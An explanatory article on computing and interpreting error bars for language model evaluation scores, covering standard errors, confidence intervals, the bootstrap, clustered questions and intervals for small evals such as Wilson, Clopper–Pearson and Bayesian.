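# How error bars on a language model checkpoint's scores are computed and what their size means

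## What does an error bar on a checkpoint's score show?

An error bar is a mark on a chart, usually a thin line with a short cap at each end, that shows either how uncertain a measured value is or how widely the data behind it vary. Readers easily confuse the two because they look identical. In a table, the same information appears after a ± sign or in parentheses. For language models, the value is usually a test score, often that of a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) saved at one step of training. Developers save many checkpoints during a training run and test them to follow the model's progress.

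An eval, short for evaluation, is a test made up of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. A run is one pass of a model over all the questions. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the checkpoint's score is the mean over all the questions. For example, a checkpoint from step 40,000 of training that answers 350 of 500 questions correctly in one run scores 70%. That score is exact for that run, but it is uncertain as an estimate of how the checkpoint would do on other questions of the same kind, or on a second run.

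### What chance decides

The first source of chance in a score is the choice of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats an eval's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and seeks to estimate the model's average score over that whole population. Miller acknowledges that the population is hypothetical, but under this assumption a conclusion should carry over to a new eval of the same difficulty. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the paper from Anthropic, the AI company where Miller worked, describes the aim as measuring the model's skill apart from the "luck of the draw".

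Luck in which questions an eval includes is easy to overlook because rerunning the eval does not reveal it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Suppose both models are deterministic, so a second run would reproduce every answer. The two-question lead still means little, because a different hundred questions would typically shift either count by about five. Wang calls this part of the uncertainty data noise. It disappears only when those specific questions are all that matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

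A checkpoint's answers vary too, because a language model normally picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it has computed. The same checkpoint may therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise. Random sampling is the main source of this noise, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, also lists small irregularities in hardware and in the scoring procedure. The post criticizes evaluators for often treating models as deterministic functions.

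If the developers had started from a different random seed, the checkpoint at step 40,000 would have had different weights and probably a somewhat different score. An error bar computed from one checkpoint's answers cannot include this variation. According to *error bars*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, a standard error on a test score gives no information about whether the method would work well if someone ran the training again. Such an error bar can therefore support the claim "this checkpoint scores about 70%" but not the claim "this way of training gives about 70%". The team behind *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for clinical speech models, had 12 models and 27 tasks, and found it too expensive to train every model several times. They instead repeatedly resampled the test items and recorded how much the scores moved. They also explained this choice, so readers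 know that the error bars apply to the trained models and not to the training recipes.

### One result, three different bars

The 350 correct answers out of 500 can carry at least three bars, all of them arithmetically correct.

A standard deviation is the typical distance of single values from their mean. This checkpoint's answers are scored as 350 ones and 150 zeros, which have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 45.8 percentage points. A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, such as a mean score, would have across many repeated measurements. If the same checkpoint answered many fresh sets of 500 questions, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.05 points, which is 45.8 divided by the square root of 500. A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. For this checkpoint, it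 extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the score, from 66% to 74%, so its half-width is 4 points.

| Quantity drawn | Length on each side | Ends of the bar | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of single scores | 45.8 points | 24% to 116% | How much single answers differ in score |
| Standard error | 2.05 points | 68% to 72% | The typical chance error in the 70% |
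| 95% confidence interval | 4.0 points | 66% to 74% | A range from a method that captures the true score 95% of the time |

The longest bar is more than 22 times the length of the shortest and extends past 100%, the maximum possible score. If the checkpoint still scored 70% on 50,000 questions, the standard deviation would remain 45.8 points, but the standard error would shrink to about 0.2 points. Habibzadeh (2025) explains in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data, while the standard error reflects the precision of the mean.

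An error bar's length can't be interpreted without knowing which quantity it shows. Suppose a chart shows a score of 70% with an unlabelled bar of 4 points on each side. If the bar is a 95% interval, that interval runs from 66% to 74%. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 62% to 78%. It could also be the standard deviation of the scores from a handful of runs on the same questions, in which case it doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Few newcomers know to ask which quantity a bar shows. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% of the students mentioned standard deviations when they explained error bars, 6% mentioned standard errors and 2% mentioned confidence intervals.

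### How to read a 95% interval

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in 1934, and its meaning depends on repeated sampling. Suppose a thousand laboratories each draw their own 500 questions, run the step-40,000 checkpoint on them and compute a 95% interval. The intervals will differ because the scores differ. If the method works as intended, about 950 intervals will contain the checkpoint's true score and about 50 will miss it, though no laboratory can tell from its own data whether its interval is one of the 50. The share of intervals that contain the true score is the method's coverage.

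The interval "66% to 74%" therefore comes from a procedure that captures the true score in 95% of repetitions, as long as the procedure's assumptions hold. It is often misread as meaning that the true score has a 95% probability of lying between 66% and 74%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject this reading because the true value is either inside those two numbers or outside them, and the 95% refers only to how often such intervals contain the true value across many studies. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, attribute the mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. They also blame the name "confidence interval", and suggest that "coverage procedure" would have been more accurate.

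Suppose several larger evals with the same kind of questions had already put this checkpoint near 62%. Hardly anyone would then believe there was a 95% chance that its true score was above 66%. But the interval from the 500 questions would be the same, because its calculation doesn't use the earlier results. Calculating a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true score requires an assumption about which scores were plausible beforehand, as in Bayesian intervals.

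This misreading is widespread. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. In the best-known study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Even the appendix to *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark that documents its error bars unusually well, with the confidence level (90%) and the full formula, describes the computed interval as "the range that would contain the true underlying accuracy in 90%" of repeated experiments. Read literally, this is close to one of the six false statements, because the true accuracy is fixed and the interval changes from one experiment to the next.

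A 95% interval predicts the next result less well than people expect from its name. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a second study's estimate has an 83% chance of falling inside the first study's interval. If someone tests the checkpoint on another 500 questions and it scores 75%, that doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo (2026), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, calls the distinction between a confidence interval and its Bayesian counterpart pedantic for practical decisions. He points out that the two intervals are usually about the same when the dataset is large. That seems right for a score of 350 out of 500 with no strong prior information. However, the 95% is a property of the method, and if the method's assumptions fail, its real coverage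 may be well below 95% while the bar on the chart looks no different.

### Standard error or interval?

Arawjo's main argument is about which range error bars should show. AI companies that plot error bars at all mostly plot one standard error on each side of the score, a range with only about 68% coverage in a large sample. Viewers nevertheless tend to treat the ends of a bar as near-certain limits. For example, suppose a second checkpoint scores 75% on the same 500 questions as the one that scored 70%. With standard errors, the lower bar ends at 72% and the higher one starts at 73%. With 95% intervals, the bars overlap by almost three points. Neither chart is a proper test of whether the checkpoints differ, but the gap between the standard-error bars makes a difference look much more certain.

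The coverage of a standard error bar also depends on the sample size. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, notes that the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. The lower figure applies when someone averages three runs and plots the standard error of the three scores. An author who labels a bar "95% interval" at least commits to that coverage, whatever the sample size.

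For tables, Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions. I see no real conflict with Arawjo's seemingly opposite advice, which is about charts.

Readers of a table can easily double a printed standard error, but viewers of a chart see the length of the bar before they read the caption. Arawjo also wants developers to report standard errors, but not to draw them as error bars. Printing the standard error in the table and drawing the 95% interval on the chart satisfies both.

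### What the caption has to state

Evaluation reports don't consistently state what their error bars show. Among the examples Arawjo collected, Scale AI published scores with a ± but didn't say what the number after it meant, and Anthropic captioned a chart "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", giving the method but not what the bars represented. The only report Arawjo came across with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

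NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, tries to enforce better reporting of error bars through a checklist, and it rejects without review any paper that lacks one. Authors should state which sources of variability the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if labeled as such. The conference also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as the 116% in the table above.

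Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, doubts that this helps. Recht describes how a single line about error bars in the 2021 checklist had grown into a long paragraph by 2024, and asks who benefits from the additions. With an eval of 15 questions, Recht argues, one should simply look at the answers. That is good advice for so small an eval, but it is much less practical for 500 questions and dozens of checkpoints, and it doesn't justify drawing an error bar without a label. The label takes half a line, and without it a reader can misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of 2 or even 22.

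For a checkpoint's score, a reader should look for four things in the caption:

- the quantity drawn: a standard deviation, a standard error, or an interval with its confidence level
- what the authors repeated, whether in fact or by calculation: the draw of questions, the model's answers, or the training run
- the number of questions
- the number of repeats, such as five runs over the same questions

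The NeurIPS item on error bars covers the quantity and the source of variability but neither count. This caption would be enough for the running example: "Step-40,000 checkpoint, 500 questions, one evaluation run, one training run. The bar is a 95% confidence interval that accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers."

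## How is the error bar computed from a single run?

The usual calculation needs only the list of question scores from one run. For the step-40,000 checkpoint, that list contains 350 ones and 150 zeros.

### From scores to an interval

Miller writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the checkpoint's average score on that question over infinitely many attempts and ε_i is the random difference between this attempt's score and that average. x_i is also random because the questions are sampled from a larger population. The mean of the observed scores is the natural estimate of the mean over that population. We can't tell from one run how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions and how much from the answers, but the split doesn't affect the width of the error bar because the observed scores include both sources of variation.

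The standard error follows from a rule about variance, which is the square of the standard deviation: the variances of independent quantities add up.

1. A single score has variance Var(s).
2. The sum of n independent scores has variance n × Var(s).
3. Dividing the sum by n gives the mean, and divides the variance by n². The mean therefore has variance Var(s)/n.
4. The square root of this is the standard error:

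SE = √(Var(s)/n)

The population variance Var(s) is unknown, so evaluators estimate it from the scores they have. They add up each score's squared distance from the sample mean and divide by n − 1.

For right-or-wrong scores there is a shortcut. Zero and one are their own squares, so if a share p of the answers is right, the mean of the squared scores is also p. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). The formula becomes

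SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 350 correct answers out of 500, p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00042, and the square root is 0.0205, or the 2.05 percentage points given earlier.

Turning this into an interval requires the Central Limit Theorem. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, state it, the mean of a large enough sample approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), whatever the distribution of the single values. That is useful here because the single values are only ever 0 or 1, which looks nothing like a bell curve. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the center, so the 95% confidence interval is

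score ± 1.96 × SE

Multiplying the checkpoint's standard error of 2.05 points by 1.96 gives a half-width of 4.0 points. Bowyer and colleagues argue against this calculation for evals with fewer than a few hundred questions, but it works well with 500 questions and a score of 70%.

### Partial credit

Some scoring rules give fractional scores. F1, which is common for short text answers, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer with the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer.

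The shortcut formula makes the bar too wide when some scores are fractions. A fraction between 0 and 1 is larger than its square, so the mean of the squares is less than p, and the variance is less than p(1 − p). Suppose half of the 500 answers score 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The mean is still 0.7, but the standard deviation is only 0.2, so the correct half-width is 1.8 points, while the shortcut gives 4.0.

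Miller found this mistake in Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models. The report used the right-or-wrong formula for all its intervals, including those for F1. *inspect_ai.scorer*, a reference page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, treats the mistake as mild because it makes an interval "a little wider than necessary" rather than misleadingly narrow. The extra width depends on the scores, though, and in the example the interval is more than twice as wide as it should be. The general formula handles both kinds of score, so there is little reason to use the shortcut when the individual scores are available.

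### What sets the width

For right-or-wrong scores, the width depends only on the accuracy and the number of questions. These are the half-widths of the 95% interval, in percentage points:

| Questions | 50% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 | ±4.3 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 | ±1.9 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 | ±1.0 |

The error bar is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Going from 500 questions to 2,000 cuts the bar from ±4.0 to ±2.0, and getting to ±1.0 at the same accuracy would take about 8,000.

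Accuracy has less effect on the error bar, at least in the middle of the range. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and is still 0.21 at 30% and 70%, so the bar changes by less than a tenth between those scores. The bar shrinks quickly as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. If later checkpoints improve from 50% to 95% on the same 500 questions, their bars shrink from ±4.4 to ±1.9 points only because the accuracy changed. The ±4.3 for 100 questions at 95% is the least reliable of the nine values because it is based on five wrong answers.

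The size of the question population doesn't appear in the formula, because Miller takes it to be infinite. But a team might run a random 500 questions from an eval of 1,000 to save money, and only want to estimate the score on all 1,000. The team then already has results for half of the questions that determine that score, so the standard error should be smaller. Survey statisticians multiply it by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of questions run and N is the number in the full set. Here that factor is 0.71, which reduces the half-width from 4.0 to 2.8 points. The correction would be wrong for a claim about the checkpoint's skill on questions of this kind in general.

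### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a description of software for very large evals, gives the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap. Applied to the checkpoint, it goes like this:

1. Take the list of 500 scores from the run.
2. Draw 500 scores from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some questions will turn up two or three times, and about 37% won't turn up at all.
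3. Compute the eval's score on the new list. It might be 71.4%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Sort the 1,000 results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval, and the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The observed scores stand in for the unseen population, so drawing from them imitates drawing new evals. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer anything again.

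When the score is a plain mean, the bootstrap reproduces the formula's standard error. The one systematic difference is that the bootstrap in effect divides by n where the usual estimate divides by n − 1. A programmer notes this in a comment in *Metrics*, from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running evals. For the checkpoint, the standard error is 2.049 points with the bootstrap and 2.051 with the usual estimate. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, although OpenAI's evals framework, among others, uses it for them.

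The bootstrap becomes useful when the eval's score isn't an average of question scores. Examples are a median, or BLEU, a measure of translation quality that pools word matches over the whole set of texts. F1 may or may not be an average, depending on how it is computed. If the software computes an F1 for every answer and then averages them, the formula applies. But in a classification task, the software may count the correct and incorrect labels over the entire eval and compute a single F1 from the counts. No question then has its own score, so there is no variance of question scores to compute. Bowyer and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team left out intervals for measures that aren't simple averages. A bootstrap would have supplied them, though in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow on small evals.

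Stan's *Error statistics from the bootstrap*, part of the manual for a statistics program, suggests around a hundred resamples for a standard error and more for the ends of a 95% interval, because these depend on rare extreme results. Extra resamples make the computed bar more stable from one calculation to the next, but they can't make it narrower because they add no information about the checkpoint.

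### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the scores on different questions are independent, but in many evals they aren't. DROP and RACE, two reading tests, have several questions about each passage. MGSM has the same 250 school math problems in each of ten languages. A checkpoint that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one. The formula counts both equally, so the error bar is too narrow. The bootstrap described above has the same problem because it draws questions one at a time.

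Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related questions, such as all those on one passage. The formula adds a correction to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. When the mean is 0.7, a right answer lies 0.3 above it and a wrong answer 0.7 below. A pair of right answers therefore adds 0.09 to the sum, a pair of wrong answers adds 0.49, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.21. If answers on the same passage are unrelated, these three cases occur 49%, 9% and 42% of the time, and the contributions cancel out on average. If answers on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

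Suppose the checkpoint's 500 questions are in fact 100 passages with five questions each, and scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. This means that after one right answer on a passage, the checkpoint's chance of getting another question on it right is 79%, and after a wrong answer it is 49%. For clusters of equal size there is a quick way to compute the effect:

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

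where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation. The expression under the root is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and its square root is 1.48. The standard error rises from 2.05 to 3.04 points and the half-width from 4.0 to about 6.0, so the interval now runs from 64% to 76%. The 500 questions are worth about as much as 227 independent ones. In the extreme case of a correlation of 1, each passage would act as a single question and the half-width would be ±9.0, the value in the table for 100 questions.

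Miller measured the effect on three real evals, using Anthropic's models:

| Eval | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Given MGSM's ratio, the design effect formula implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the running example is realistic. RACE-H, the high-school part of RACE, has only three or four questions per passage and a correlation of roughly 0.1, so ignoring the clusters changes its error bar little. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and its 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about a thousand independent ones. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow, the opposite of its error with F1.

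The correlation can also be far higher than in these evals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of math problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates, and measured a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. Qiu then simulated 1,000 draws of a 100-problem eval. With 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points from end to end in both cases, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. (The 99% is too high for the reason given earlier: the problems came from a limited pool, and the ordinary formula doesn't allow for that.)

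Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, a coding eval. Even a correlation this small matters when many tasks come from each repository. The standard deviation was about a quarter higher with 40 tasks from two repositories than with 40 tasks chosen at random.

Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which means whatever is assumed to have been picked at random, such as the passages in a reading test. Subject areas are usually not picked at random, because a new version of a science eval would again have physics and chemistry questions in similar proportions. Correlation within a subject is therefore not by itself a reason to widen the error bar. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, then simulated evals drawn from them.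 When each simulated eval took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, the ordinary interval, which ignores clustering, covered the true score only 58% of the time. When every simulated eval had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the same interval covered it 99% of the time.

A clustered standard error is reliable only with enough clusters, because it estimates how much they differ from each other. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole passages instead of single questions, has the same requirement. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, coverage was 53%. The running example's 100 passages should be plenty. For evals with few clusters, Qiu suggests estimating the correlation ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and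 multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For accuracy on single attempts, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% in the designs that concentrated questions in few clusters.

### What eval software reports

Most evaluators rely on their software to calculate the standard error, which it prints next to the score. Many published error bars probably come straight from this default output.

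Most scoring functions in Inspect, UK AISI's software, report accuracy and a standard error, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Those for exact matches and F1 report a mean instead of accuracy. Inspect uses the general formula for the standard error, so it can handle partial credit. Users can also request an interval. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists a function that computes a 95% interval with a multiplier from Student's t distribution. This multiplier is slightly larger than 1.96 because the variance is estimated from the data, but the difference is negligible with 500 questions. For right-or-wrong scores, the page recommends the Wilson interval instead, because its ends always stay between 0% and 100%. Inspect also offers a bootstrap, which uses 1,000 resamples by default.

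The lm-evaluation-harness likewise returns a standard error with each score but no interval, as the sample output in its *Python API* shows. It uses the formula for means and the bootstrap for other metrics. Its *Entry Points* gives the default number of resamples as 100,000, and a user can set it to zero to save time. Setting it to zero also turns off the standard errors for plain accuracy, even though they don't need the bootstrap.

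Neither program accounts for clusters by default. Inspect can if the user labels each question with its cluster and names that label when requesting the standard error. The example in its documentation clusters GPQA, a science eval, by question category. If the categories are broad subjects like physics and chemistry, that is a poor example to copy, because a new version of the eval would cover the same subjects and there would be so few clusters. In the harness, the function for the standard error of a mean accepts only a list of scores, so a user has to compute the clustered standard error themselves using the saved results.

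In the running example, both programs would by default print a standard error of about 0.0205. A developer who draws that number as the error bar gets ±2 points, but the 95% interval that accounts for the grouping of questions by passage is ±6 points. Miller suggests that tables of results list the number of clusters beside the number of questions (here, 100 passages and 500 questions) so that readers can see whether the standard error should be clustered.

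## What if there are few questions, or the score is near 0% or 100%?

Suppose the developers also give the step-40,000 checkpoint a small eval of 20 tool-use tasks, and it completes 19 of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 points, and a 95% interval from 85% to 105%, although no checkpoint can score above 100%. If the checkpoint completes all 20, p(1 − p) is zero and the error bar has no length, even though 20 successes don't prove that the checkpoint never fails.

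### Why the usual formula breaks down

The formula uses the observed score in place of the checkpoint's unknown true accuracy, which can make the error bar far too small when the score is near 0% or 100%. For example, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% completes all 20 tasks in 12% of runs, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 20 successes always gives 20 successes. Inspect's slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution doesn't help either, because the standard error it multiplies is zero.

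The interval also passes 100% because a normal interval extends equally far in both directions, while the checkpoint's possible results are lopsided. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 95% completes 19 of 20 tasks on average, so it can do only one better than that but several worse. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the interval passes 0% or 100% when the rarer outcome's share of the answers is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With 20 questions that threshold is 16%, so 17 correct answers are enough. With 500 questions it is 0.8%.

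Poor coverage is harder to notice than an interval with impossible ends. If the true accuracy is 95%, a checkpoint makes no errors in 36% of runs on 20 tasks, and each of those runs gives a zero-length bar at 100% that misses the true value. Adding up the binomial probabilities of the results whose intervals contain the true value shows that the nominal 95% interval has a real coverage of 64%.

Adding questions generally helps, but it can sometimes make the normal interval less reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, which could be the rate at which a checkpoint gives harmful answers. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from runs with exactly one harmful answer, which happen about 15% of the time. The interval for such a run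 just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials, but with 592 it ends at 0.4997% and misses the true rate.

Many textbooks allow the normal interval when both outcomes have an expected count of at least 5, or 10 in stricter versions. Brown and colleagues show that with the threshold of 5, coverage can be as low as 87.5%, however large the sample. Even at a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is only 91.9% with 40 questions.

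### A test with known answers

Small evals are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention AIME, which has 15 competition math problems, and MLE-bench, which has 75 machine learning competitions. They also note that evaluators often split a large benchmark into subtasks, each of which may be small.

Nobody can check whether an interval contains a real model's true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated evals. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 evals at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 evals in total. They computed intervals for every eval by several methods and measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contained the true accuracy. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds changed the coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points.

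At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller evals. True accuracies in this set-up are evenly spread, so every number of correct answers is equally likely. On three questions, two of the four possible results are "all wrong" and "all right", so half of the normal intervals have zero length and coverage can't exceed 50%. On ten questions, it can't exceed 82% for the same reason.

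The bootstrap also fell short of the promised coverage, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to the promised coverage at all four sizes. Based on separate simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evals with fewer than 100 questions.

### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

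Wilson's method, from 1927, doesn't put the observed score into the standard error. It goes through the possible true accuracies θ and keeps each one for which the observed score p is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself implies:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

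[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 19 of 20, p is 0.95 and z²/n is 0.192:

1. The center is (0.95 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.878.
2. The square root is √(0.002375 + 0.002401) = 0.0691.
3. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0691/1.192 = 0.114.
4. The interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%.

The interval's center is below the observed 95% because the formula pulls it toward 50%, strongly with 20 questions and negligibly with thousands. A chart should still show the score at 95%, with an error bar that extends further below it than above.

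The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its lower end is the accuracy at which 19 or more correct answers would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the accuracy at which 19 or fewer would. It guarantees at least 95% coverage for any accuracy and any number of questions, but its actual coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval longer than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs the guarantee.

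| Method, nominal 95% | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives differ from each other by about a point, while the normal formula puts the lower end of the error bar about nine points too high for 19 correct answers and 16 points too high for 20.

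### What a credible interval means

The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy was before the run. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed answers, and rescaling, gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each accuracy is after the run. For right-or-wrong scores the posterior is a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1:

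Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number wrong)

For 19 of 20 this is Beta(20, 2), and its middle 95% runs from 76.2% to 98.8%.

This range is a credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the checkpoint's true accuracy lies inside it. The Wilson interval has nearly the same ends, but it is a confidence interval, so we can't interpret it this way. The posterior also gives other probabilities, such as a 64% chance that the true accuracy is above 90%.

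These probabilities all depend on the prior, and critics object that the choice of prior can be arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues reply that with a uniform prior, the eval results determine the error bar, without any opinion about how good the model should be. A more specific prior could shorten the bar, but it would do so reliably only if it were correct, and evaluators rarely have the information needed to choose such a prior.

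The prior is also open to question because the main simulation drew true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative tests, drawing true accuracies from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide on small evals, but less so as the number of questions grew, and their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal interval. A somewhat wide interval is a much smaller problem than the zero-length one that the normal method gives at a score of 0% or 100%.

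Choosing a different reasonable prior changes the interval modestly. For up to 40 trials, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one based on the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to accuracies near 0% and 100%. With 19 of 20 correct, the Jeffreys prior shifts the interval to 78.9%–99.5%. With 20 of 20 correct, it raises the lower end to 88.3%, more than four points above the uniform prior's. Brown and colleagues suggest using the Clopper–Pearson value for the lower end in that case, because the Jeffreys interval's coverage drops near 100%.

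### Clusters, pairs and F1

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas assume independent questions, so they don't account for several questions being about the same passage. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evals in which accuracy varied from one group of questions to another. On small evals, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group gave intervals with the right coverage; the ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not.

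That model has no simple formula for the interval, so the software draws 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and strength of grouping from the prior, weights each one by how well it fits the results, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the weighted accuracies. The interval's coverage stayed close to the intended level in tests where the overall accuracy was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The strength of grouping in those tests still came from the distribution the model assumed, so coverage could be worse on an eval with unusually strong grouping.

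Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals for the difference in accuracy between two models that answer the same questions. On small evals, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had much too little coverage. Their preferred Bayesian method estimates both accuracies together with the correlation between the two models' answers. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong scores deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is plausible for any method that weights random draws from a prior, because fewer of the draws fit the results as the amount of data grows. Such a method is best used only on the small evals it was designed for.

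To compute a Bayesian interval for an F1 computed from total counts, the software first counts the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. It adds one to each count, draws a few thousand plausible sets of proportions from the resulting posterior and computes F1 for each set. The interval is the middle 95% of those F1 values. In the simulations, its coverage stayed close to nominal, unlike the bootstrap's.

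### When the normal formula is good enough

The normal formula works well on large evals, and Bowyer and colleagues agree. For the 350 correct answers out of 500, Wilson gives 65.8% to 73.9%, and the normal formula gives nearly the same interval, 66.0% to 74.0%. They still recommend the alternatives for evals of any size, because these take no more effort, do no worse on large evals, and spare evaluators from having to decide whether an eval is large enough. They deliberately don't name a minimum number of questions.

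When choosing how to compute the interval, the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, is more useful than the total number of questions. If a model gets only one of 592 questions wrong, the interval depends almost entirely on that one answer, even though the eval isn't small. When the smaller count is only a few, the Wilson interval is a good default.

Arawjo's evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, a cutoff Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. This is close to Recht's advice to read the answers when there are so few, though a Wilson interval from 10 questions would at least show how little they establish.

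### No failures in 300 trials

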